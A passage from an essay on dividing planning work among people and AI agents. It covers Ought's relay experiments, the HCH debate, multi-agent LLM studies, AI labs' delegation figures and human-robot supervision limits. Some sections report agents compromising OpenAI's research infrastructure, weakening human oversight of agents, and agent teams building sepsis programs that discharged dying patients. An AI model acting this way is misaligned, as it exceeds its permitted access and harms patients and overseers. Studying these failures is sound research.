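Ought, a research non-profit, had people solve programming puzzles in relay from September to November 2018. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of problems that need some mathematics and a short program. An easy one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes, then left the code and a shared document of notes for the next, who had seen none of the earlier work, until somebody had the right answer.

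The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of total work. Ought estimated that one of its players, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, one person could finish 32 problems in 48 hours.

That comparison is unfair to the relay, and Ought cautioned that it had never rigorously compared the two methods. The players spread their turns over many problems, averaging about seven turns per problem, and only 25 problems had a chain of more than five people. Most players were also new to the format and might have developed better habits with practice. Ought concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient on puzzles like these.

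The players' difficulties are more informative than the score. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document with no clear next step. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on a problem and none found the mistake in a single line of its code. Turns went well when the previous player had left a job that required no understanding of the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

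Ten-minute turns may have been too short. Before anyone had played, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah predicted that a relay would be more than 50 times slower than one person on a hard problem. He later said he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. To see why, suppose each player needs eight minutes to read the problem and the notes, and the solution takes another 60 minutes of work.

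| Length of turn | Working time per turn | Turns needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 30 | 5 hours |
| 15 minutes | 7 minutes | 9 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 22 minutes | 3 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| One person throughout | 60 minutes | 1 | 1 hour 8 minutes |

*An invented example. It assumes that the notes never get longer and that nobody repeats earlier work.*

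A relay also loses the main advantage of HCH, since the players work one after another instead of all at once. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists the group's projects, including Mosaic, a tool that let people split questions into a tree.

### Judging one step of an argument

Ought (2020) tested a stricter division of labour, in which people judged one step of an argument without seeing the others. An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The employee then argued for the claim using subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A colleague added quotations that undermined the argument. One judge might see only the claim and its subclaims, while another saw only a subclaim and its quotations. Ought counted the claim as true if the judges accepted every step.

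The judges did no better than chance when they saw a claim with no evidence. With a full tree of evidence, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. They would have scored 51% by rejecting every claim. But judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought chose the rule for combining their answers after seeing the data. Another plausible rule gave an accuracy of 59%. Ought also could not show that trees with subclaims did better than a claim supported directly by quotations.

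When judges accepted a false claim, it was usually because they overlooked missing evidence. For example, one false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was actually excited about its artistic treatment of history. The critic could object only by quoting the review, and it could not quote anything to show that evidence was missing.

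The method also took a lot of work for what it achieved. A review is about 5,000 characters long and takes a few minutes to read, but Ought collected about 32 judgments for each full tree. Ought hopes to eventually use the method on material too long or technical for the judges to read, but this study didn't test that. The people who built the trees had read the whole review, so the study divided up the work of checking an argument but not of planning one.

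Longer arguments would need much more reliable judges. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, independently, a sound argument with four steps passes 66% of the time. One with 100 steps passes about once in 38,000 attempts. For it to pass 90% of the time, the judges would have to accept each sound step about 99.9% of the time.

### The question that nobody asks

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks Ought's disappointing results were predictable. He says anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows that people are bad at dividing problems, though he presents this as an uncharitable intuition and says his considered view is kinder. A participant told him that relay players mostly repeated one another's work until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the puzzle in one turn. Ought's own account doesn't mention this.

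Wentworth's best evidence comes from ordinary business. A shop owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually get a better contract. He has seen the same gap between product designers and programmers. Firms would gain a lot by closing it, but nobody has found a general way to do so.

The bridge example shows how even a good division of questions can miss a crucial link between them. Suppose the copy who looks into the repair discovers that in 20 years the port will need a taller bridge. This doesn't affect a repair that lasts ten years, so he leaves it out of his answer. But it means that the new bridge will last only 20 years and cost $750,000 a year, so the town should choose the repair. Every copy answered his question correctly. Hugh could have avoided the mistake by asking about the port, but he would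 have needed to know about it to think of asking.

An engineer who agreed with Wentworth described the same problem in hardware design. The best fix for a laser problem is sometimes a different algorithm, so the members of a ten-person team constantly have to explain things to one another. He expected the project to collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

Wentworth argues that a hard project contains many smaller problems, and a single one that people can't divide may ruin it, even if people can divide the rest. If each of 300 subproblems has a 99% chance of dividing cleanly, there is only a 5% chance that they all do.

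He also expects persuasive errors to travel up the tree. A copy near the bottom might ignore its question and argue that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If the copy above is convinced, it passes the argument on. If one answer in 1,000 is like this, a tree of 364 copies has about a 30% chance of containing at least one. A tree of a million copies would contain about 1,000 such answers, and the most persuasive are the most likely to reach the top. This can happen even if every copy is honest and doing its best.

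Experiments would help, because a false but attractive answer is less likely to survive a test. Wentworth says he would be a lot more optimistic about a tree whose members could run experiments. The success of the Equational Theories Project, where Lean rejected faulty proofs however persuasive, is consistent with this.

### Whether copies would have the same trouble

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, replied that HCH might not fail in the way companies do. Many of a company's problems come from conflicting interests, and copies of one person would have few of those. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a short essay from 2019, he listed costs of such conflicts, such as auditing employees who may be serving themselves and losing good deals because one side knows more than the other. These costs grow faster than the number of people, which is one reason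 companies stop growing. If all the workers were AI systems devoted to the chief executive's aims, nearly all of these costs would disappear.

Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. People with a common goal still have to find out what the others know and which part of the work caused a success or a failure. Honest people also tend to reflexively play down evidence against their own answers, and copies of them would too.

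Another participant in the discussion supported him with the example of a shared house. Early in the Covid pandemic, the housemates spent hours each week negotiating who could do what. Most of the negotiation stopped once they agreed that anyone could do anything, but had to pay the house $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The housemates already trusted one another, so the price must have helped mainly by letting each of them know how much a risk mattered to the rest. The price of tin helped Hayek's tin users in the same way.

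Dai accepted that finding out such things takes a lot of work, but said that HCH in theory has an infinite supply of free labour to do it. He was sceptical of HCH for other reasons. Shah added that an organisation made of one AI model could use much more elaborate procedures, because its developers would have to set them up only once, while a human organisation has to teach its procedures to every new employee. Wentworth accepted this argument but thought researchers should then make the procedures central to their proposals and test them on people.

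Dai's reply seems strong for AI workers but weak for the people who direct them, because a planning committee can't fill its seats with copies of its best member, its members have conflicting interests, and their labour is expensive.

### Aircraft, Go and research

Wentworth accepts that assembly lines and markets, the obvious examples, show that people can divide very large tasks. An assembly line works because engineers who understand the car plan the steps beforehand, which is worth the effort when the line will make thousands of cars. A competitive market works best when products are interchangeable, so buyers can change suppliers without knowing how any of them operates. Both organise production that people repeat many times, whereas a new project may need its plan only once.

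Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He grants that a company like Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because thousands of people can work on different parts. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. He knows of no way to pool people's skill at strategy as prediction markets pool their beliefs about events in the near future, and companies are often worse at strategy than their smartest employee.

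He cites Kasparov's victory over the World as further evidence, but that game arguably counts against him, since the World Team probably played better than its strongest regular member. Kasparov also apparently read the team's public forum during the game, which makes his win less impressive. But a board of directors can rarely refute a bad plan as conclusively as the team could refute a bad move.

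*AGIs as collectives* points out that no single human was intelligent enough to take over the world from the chimpanzees, but millions of people managed it together because each generation inherited what earlier ones had learned. This is good evidence that groups can be much more capable than their members. The process took many thousands of years, though, so we can infer little from it about what a committee can do in a week.

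Nate Soares is worried about research that has to finish by a deadline. He says alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that quadrupling the number of skilled people doesn't cut the time to about a quarter. Each new researcher with real vision starts a new direction instead of speeding up the others. He guesses that assistants and support staff can make one such person perhaps twice as fast. He has tried several ways to get leading researchers to work in the same direction, and they all failed. In his simplest model, every direction takes 30 years, so adding visionaries saves no time.

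Research directions vary in length, as Soares admits, so adding people helps a little even if each pursues a separate direction. Suppose each direction is equally likely to take any time between 20 and 40 years. One researcher can expect to finish in 30 years, and the fastest of four in 24. If the four could divide the work on one 30-year direction perfectly, they would need seven and a half. Soares's evidence is one person's impression of a small, young field, and he thinks other sciences began the same way. Mathematicians on the Equational Theories Project did combine their work, but they had already agreed on what counted as progress.

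### The same experiments with language models

Language models make these ideas much easier to test, and they remove office politics from the experiment. In an early test, EleutherAI, an open research group, found that breaking arithmetic problems into small pieces let GPT-3 solve ones it otherwise couldn't. Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) reports that dividing a problem consistently works better than answering it in one go, though newer reasoning models often divide problems without help.

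Answering in one go is an easy benchmark to beat, because the divided version usually gets more computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) used something close to the equal-time benchmark, giving both sides the same budget for thinking on questions that required several linked facts. In one multi-agent arrangement, a planner wrote a list of steps, a separate agent carried out each step, and another agent combined the results without trying to solve the question itself. A single agent did better.

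Dividing work among agents does more damage when each step depends on the last. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites results from PlanCraft, a strictly sequential planning task, on which every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Each agent in a team has to describe its result to the next, which is unnecessary when one agent does every step.

Division can still win when somebody divides the task well. Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab provide the most striking case. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent chose only one move, and several agents voted on it until one answer was k votes ahead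 of any other. If an agent is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves, so the agents have about a 99% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Without voting, an agent that is right 99% of the time would typically fail after about 100 moves.

As with Condorcet's majorities, voting makes results worse if each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. Ought's judges would often have been in this position, because on average they rated most of the false claims as more likely true than false. Meyerson and colleagues also assumed the steps were known in advance and left open how to find a good division. Their system therefore carries out a plan extremely reliably, but someone else has to supply it.

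There is some evidence that people were still useful for deciding how to divide problems in early 2026. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes a system that divides problems into parts. On all four of the paper's benchmarks, it beat a baseline that had the same amount of text to work with but didn't divide the problem. When the researchers replaced the human-written examples of how to divide a problem with general instructions, scores fell by an average of 70%. They conclude that current models need humans to think about how to split a task. But their tests included fairly small models such as Qwen3-32B, and leading agents now routinely divide up large programming jobs themselves.

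The closest successor to Ought's relay is an experiment in Yibo Liu's *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026). Liu built 56 small games whose hidden rules fit into 300 characters. A single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In the relay, eight agents played once each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. All six models tested learned less in the relay. After eight turns, the relay had reached only the level that the single agent reached after about four.

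Liu then varied the hand-over to find the cause. When each new agent could read the complete record of earlier games, the relay did as well as the single agent. When agents still received a 300-character note, but its writer could consult the complete record, the relay closed 70 to 82% of the gap in the games where the gap was largest. Asking for better notes hardly helped. Most of the damage therefore came from summarising summaries. An agent that has played once can't tell which odd details will matter later, so it leaves them out, as Hugh's copy left out the port.

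These agents lost information even though they had no careers to protect, which supports Wentworth's side of his argument with Dai. But a full record removed the loss, so replacing one worker with another need not be harmful in itself.

This is hard to apply directly to human planners, who know less than a language model when they start a shift and read far more slowly. They may also be better at deciding what to pass on. Liu based the design on a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which people played unfamiliar video games in chains of eight. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next, and the chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But those games were simple enough to explain in a message. On a harder problem, Liu's advice to write each summary from the full record would take people a lot of time to follow. By the end of Ought's longest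 chain, the next player had ten minutes to read a record of nearly seven hours of work.

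## AI laboratories and firms directing many agents

By late 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies were handing tasks to AI agents throughout the day, often to several at once. This is the closest anyone has come in practice to a human planner with a staff of short-horizon AI workers. The resemblance is only partial because nobody trained these agents to ignore the future, and an agent with a long task does a good deal of planning itself. The companies have begun to publish figures on what their agents finish alone and what people still have to do.

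### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, sorted the work of building AI models into six kinds, using a scheme from Epoch AI:

- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build code and datasets.
- Run training and tests, and operate the hardware.
- Analyse experiments, models and outside work.
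- Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

OpenAI classified the text its researchers' coding agents produced. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text.

The amount of text is a poor guide to who does the planning, though. A decision to drop one project and start another fits in a sentence, while the code to carry it out may run to thousands of lines. Even if agents had chosen every project at OpenAI, planning would have been a tiny fraction of their output. OpenAI's own description is better evidence. The company says people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

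OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction and can carry out research tasks that someone else has clearly defined, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

In November OpenAI followed up with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). As The Rundown AI reported in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

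OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could produce a rise like this even if the agents didn't improve. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If easy tasks go from 10% to 65% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate goes from 24% to 46%. Some of the actual rise is probably due to better agents, because OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. But knowing what to delegate is a planning skill, and researchers may well have improved at it.

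A 46% success rate can save less than 46% of a researcher's time. Suppose she hands over 100 three-hour tasks, spends half an hour explaining and checking each one, and does the failed ones herself. She spends 50 hours on supervision and 162 on the failures, so she saves 88 of the 300 hours. She would save 187 hours at a 79% success rate, and only 25 hours at a 25% success rate.

This example slightly understates what the agents can do, because a stuck agent often needs only a hint to recover. By OpenAI's September count, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded over the previous six months. The planner therefore still has work to do after she assigns the task.

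### Why the laboratories' figures differ

Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Both can be true because deciding what code should do is a different job from writing it. Google had announced in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, but engineers had to approve that code too, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

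| Laboratory | What it counted | AI's share | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October | Delegated tasks of 2–4 hours | 46% | Set the task |
| OpenAI, October | Delegated tasks of 4–8 hours | 35% | Set the task |
| Anthropic, August | Research and development, weighted by human working time | 26% | Gave a broad instruction and supervised |
| Google DeepMind, October | Code changes | About 12% | Neither steered nor contributed |

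*The last figure is what remains after the 88% that needed a human.*

OpenAI counted only tasks that a researcher had thought worth giving to an agent, while Google DeepMind counted code changes of every kind, so the table doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are four times as independent as Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's index relies partly on ratings by its own model, Claude. Under Anthropic's definition, an agent can lead a piece of work while a person supervises it.

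Company statements about the overall effect are even harder to interpret. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Perhaps AI now helps people a great deal but does little alone. Even so, the two statements are hard to reconcile unless a lot changed in the few weeks between them.

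### Who chooses the work

At OpenAI, individual researchers seem to choose most of their agents' tasks, within limits that the company sets. In interviews for the November report, some researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", The Rundown AI reported. They said that the ideas they discussed behind one flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. OpenAI's position, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), is that "humans are still central to AI development".

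OpenAI's response to an emergency gives the clearest view of how the company and its researchers divide up the planning. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities led the company to confine the model to more secure research environments.

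In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers quickly moved most of it to other models, whose computing power rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the sample, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

The company ruled out one option, and researchers who knew their own experiments filled the gap within days. This division of labour fits Hayek's argument about local knowledge. But we can infer little from it about the quality of the experiments, because a fully occupied data centre may be running second-rate ones. OpenAI also didn't explain in September whether executives, team leads or a committee normally allocates computing power.

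Redirecting people takes longer than redirecting computers. OpenAI's staff effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributes the increase to new hires, transfers from other areas, and the aftermath of the July incident.

Leaving the longest-range choices to people makes technical sense, at least for now. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents do best at programming because a computer can check the result and errors show up quickly. Long-range planning has no such check, and an early mistake affects every later step. This is an argument that agents are weak planners, but only a partial argument that people are better ones, because people who plan without feedback have the same problem, as the grant panels showed.

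### Ten minutes of attention per hour of work

OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, or about 46 hours. The figure was 3.1 workdays in mid-August, and before June the agents ran for less total time than the researchers worked. A researcher who spent all eight hours of her day supervising an average set of agents would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work, and in practice she has less because she also has meetings, reading and her own research.

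More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at their daily peak, on average. OpenAI's September figures include subagents, which an agent starts by itself to help with its task, so a peak of four may be one agent and three subagents working on a single project. The average is also probably well above what a typical researcher uses. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, while one at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

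Coding-agent use at OpenAI has been doubling roughly every month, though some of the growth in value comes from a shift to more expensive models (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). At that rate, a committee meeting quarterly to set rules for agents would find about eight times as much use at each meeting as at the last.

In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, though most presumably assumed they would keep their own jobs. This suggests they would rather have more AI workers than more colleagues to plan with.

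*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents wears away the skills that supervision needs. People who approve one permission request after another stop reading them closely. The paper cites research in which even experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who rarely do a task themselves also lose the ability to notice when somebody else does it badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factory and aircraft automation in 1983.

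The human part in directing an agent can shrink to approving its work. In one repair Anthropic describes, Claude found the fault in a broken software pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer had the final decision, but everything she knew about the problem probably came from Claude. If she approves fifty such requests in a row, it is hard to tell whether she is judging each one or approving them automatically.

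Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies train supervisors to recognise fatigue, rotate them and build in deliberate pauses. A lone planner can't do this, so institutions have an advantage apart from pooling opinions. However, Ought's programming relay suggests that with rotation, each new supervisor would spend part of the shift working out what the last one was doing. The recommendations also come from a position paper, so they still need testing on people who direct agents all day.

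### Where the work piles up

The best field evidence comes from ordinary software firms. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed records of 300 million events, including code updates, task tickets and calendar entries, at 718 firms. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the economists could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not.

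Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, work was delayed at code review, where a colleague checks a change before the firm accepts it. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French article apparently about the same research, reports that review time rose by 49% and requests for revision nearly doubled.

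An invented example shows how this can happen. Five programmers each work 30 hours a week. A change takes five hours to write and one to review, so the team completes 25 a week. With agents, writing a change takes only one hour of a programmer's time. But each review takes 1.5 hours, and half of the changes need a second review of the same length.

| | Hours writing, per change | Hours reviewing, per change | Changes per week |
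|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 5 | 1 | 25 |
| With agents, everyone reviews | 1 | 2.25 | 46 |
| With agents, only two people may review | 1 | 2.25 | 27 |

Writing code is five times as fast, but the team completes less than twice as many changes. If only the two senior programmers may approve changes, the gain almost disappears, even though their approval caused no delay before. So a firm's rules about who can approve work may matter more than how many agents it has.

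Scientists report a similar backlog. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average they thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

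That seems right, although a backlog can grow even when testing speeds up. A laboratory that has ten ideas a month and tests eight adds two to its backlog. If AI helps it have fifteen ideas and test ten, it adds five, even though it tests more ideas than before. The survey also records what scientists believe, and they may misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

A long backlog makes choosing more important, because a longer list helps a laboratory only if somebody can tell which ideas are promising. If the laboratory picks at random, the ideas it tests will be no better on average. Grant panels could barely rank the good ideas. Many laboratories may now be limited as much by judgment as by equipment, though Codreanu and colleagues' figures can't separate the two.

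OpenAI's figures for its own experiments are ambiguous. In September it reported that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, but its computing power had also grown. In November the pseudonymous forum writer Grendel1209 noted from newer charts, in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), that experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off, although agent use had risen by about 900% since July and code per contributor had also risen sharply. If this reading is right, the extra code isn't leading to more experiments, perhaps because computing power or good ideas have run short. Or each experiment may have become more ambitious, in which case counting experiments misses the improvement.

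METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found more direct signs of acceleration at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic withheld much of the most informative evidence from publication. The gains may not extend to research with vaguer goals, the part that depends most on planning.

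### Eight coders and nobody responsible for the whole

Agents in a team can also behave less safely than one agent doing the same job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigates why, using five of Anthropic's models.

In the main task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to $1,000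 could treat only 14 people, at most half of those with sepsis.

The experiment compared a single agent writing a whole program with a team of nine agents dividing the work. The team's project manager split the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't contact one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. But capability didn't predict the gap in general. When the agents had to build a news recommender that balanced page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

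Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group each fail to prevent a harm they would have prevented alone. A coder who is responsible for one module may never run the whole program, and so never discover that it sends dying patients home. If she does discover this, she may decide that it is someone else's responsibility.

Another AI model was used to test this explanation. It read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, whether any had noticed the harm, and whether any had tried to fix it. Controlling statistically for these three behaviours removed most of the gap, as it should if they explain it.

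| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left after allowing for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

*Percentage points of sepsis cases caught, across all five models. The gains from the group chat could be due to chance.*

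The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The written specification, by contrast, hardly affected whether anyone tested the program, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious. Using both a safety lead and a written specification was the most reliable remedy.

Several measures did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having the coders review one another's work, giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, and having the manager review everything, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems. They also told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program, but telling all eight agents this worked less well than telling one.

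The statistical explanation is weaker than the experimental evidence. The model that read the transcripts already knew how each program had performed, so it may have looked harder for negligence in the bad runs, although it had to support its judgments with quotations. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The benefit of naming a lead as well as writing a specification is better supported, because the researchers changed the team's instructions directly and ran each version about 30 times per model. The benefit also appeared when teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical requests, such as help evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, a team with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did.

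Short-horizon workers would make this problem worse by design, because none of them has a reason to ask whether the assembled plan is safe. The planner can assign one worker to test the whole program. But a worker with standing authority to change anything for safety reasons is no longer doing one bounded task, so in a scheme that depends on short horizons, the safety lead should probably be a person.

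### An agent each, or one for everybody

Conflicts of interest create another problem when agents serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) found that, in four simulated settings with shared resources, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

The economics of shared resources suggests one reason a laboratory might want its agents to serve the whole group rather than individual researchers. Suppose ten researchers share a cluster of computers. An extra experiment is worth 10 points to the researcher who runs it, but it delays the other nine, who each lose 2 points. An agent that serves only her will run the experiment, but one that serves all ten won't, because the group would lose 8 points overall. If every researcher's agent runs one such experiment, each researcher gains 10 points from her own and loses 18 from the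 others', so everyone ends up worse off.

OpenAI's researchers are in much the same position, since each runs several agents on a shared pool of computing power. It is unknown whether their agents actually crowd one another out.

A single agent for everyone has drawbacks that four simulations may not capture. It has to learn what each person wants, and people who know it is sharing out something scarce have a reason to exaggerate. If it misjudges a priority, the mistake affects the whole group. Human institutions have simpler ways to manage shared resources, such as quotas, or prices like the one the housemates put on Covid risk.

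### What carries over to human institutions

The idea of diffusion of responsibility came from research on people. Srinivasan and colleagues cite John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiments on bystanders in emergencies and Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The new finding is that responsibility also diffuses in teams of agents, so part of the cause is probably the division of work itself, which a company can't fix by hiring braver people.

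The lesson for a planning committee is to name one member who must check the whole plan and can change any part of it. The benefit may be much larger or smaller with people. A human safety lead costs a salary, can be ill or overruled, and may hold up everyone else's work. On the other hand, human colleagues can talk informally, which the coders in the experiment couldn't do. A human committee can also choose a lead who thinks differently from the other members, whereas all the agents in each team were copies of one model.

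None of these studies shows whether an institution plans better than an individual. Srinivasan et al. and Paliskara et al. varied how the agents were organised, not who directed them, and the laboratories' figures describe people who mostly direct their own agents. No published experiment appears to have compared a committee with one person directing the same agents.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. Five researchers could direct 40 agents jointly, or take eight each and work separately. In a third version, one researcher would direct all 40 and have five times as long. The organisers would need to use problems whose answers they already know. The agents' setup would be easy to hold constant because magelab, software released by Srinivasan and colleagues, sets every agent's role, tools and contacts from a single file. Most of the cost would be the researchers' time.

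## Coordination costs and the speed of direction

A committee may choose better subgoals than one person and still get less done, because its workers wait while it deliberates. Nobody has measured how much this matters for AI workers, but roboticists have studied a similar problem, with a human operator planning for robots, for more than twenty years. Their results and some simple arithmetic give a rough idea of when a better plan is worth waiting for.

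### How many workers one planner can serve

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before it performs unacceptably, and on the time the operator needs to set it going again:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

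For an AI worker, the neglect time is the length of its task, and the interaction time is how long the planner takes to choose and explain the next one. If tasks last an hour and one person needs five minutes per task, she can serve 60/5 + 1 = 13 workers. By the time she has briefed the thirteenth, the first has just finished. An eleven-person committee that needs an hour per task can serve only two workers, and each worker is idle half the time.

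The formula gives an upper limit, because each robot takes more effort to direct as the number of robots grows. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides interaction time into checking which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, working out what it should do next and giving the command. Giving the command took little of the time, so a faster interface would not help much. Operators also stepped in earlier than they had to, because they saw a dead end ahead or didn't trust the robot.

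The formula also leaves out waiting time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had people supervise four simulated drones and measured how long a drone waited because the operator was busy with another or hadn't noticed that it needed help. Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mainly because of operators' failure to notice. Even when the drones were highly automated and needed the operator only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%.

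Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators did much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Suppose the planner has 13 workers, and tasks still average an hour and decisions five minutes, but both vary randomly (with exponential distributions). A worker that finishes a task then waits about 12 minutes for her, and she is busy 85% of the time. To stay at 70%, she should take on only ten workers.

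Few people direct that many agents yet. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that 28.6% of OpenAI's staff had at least five running at once at some point in a week in June, while about two-thirds of outside users never ran two at once. Some heavy users already find the work exhausting, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026).

### One person and a hundred robots

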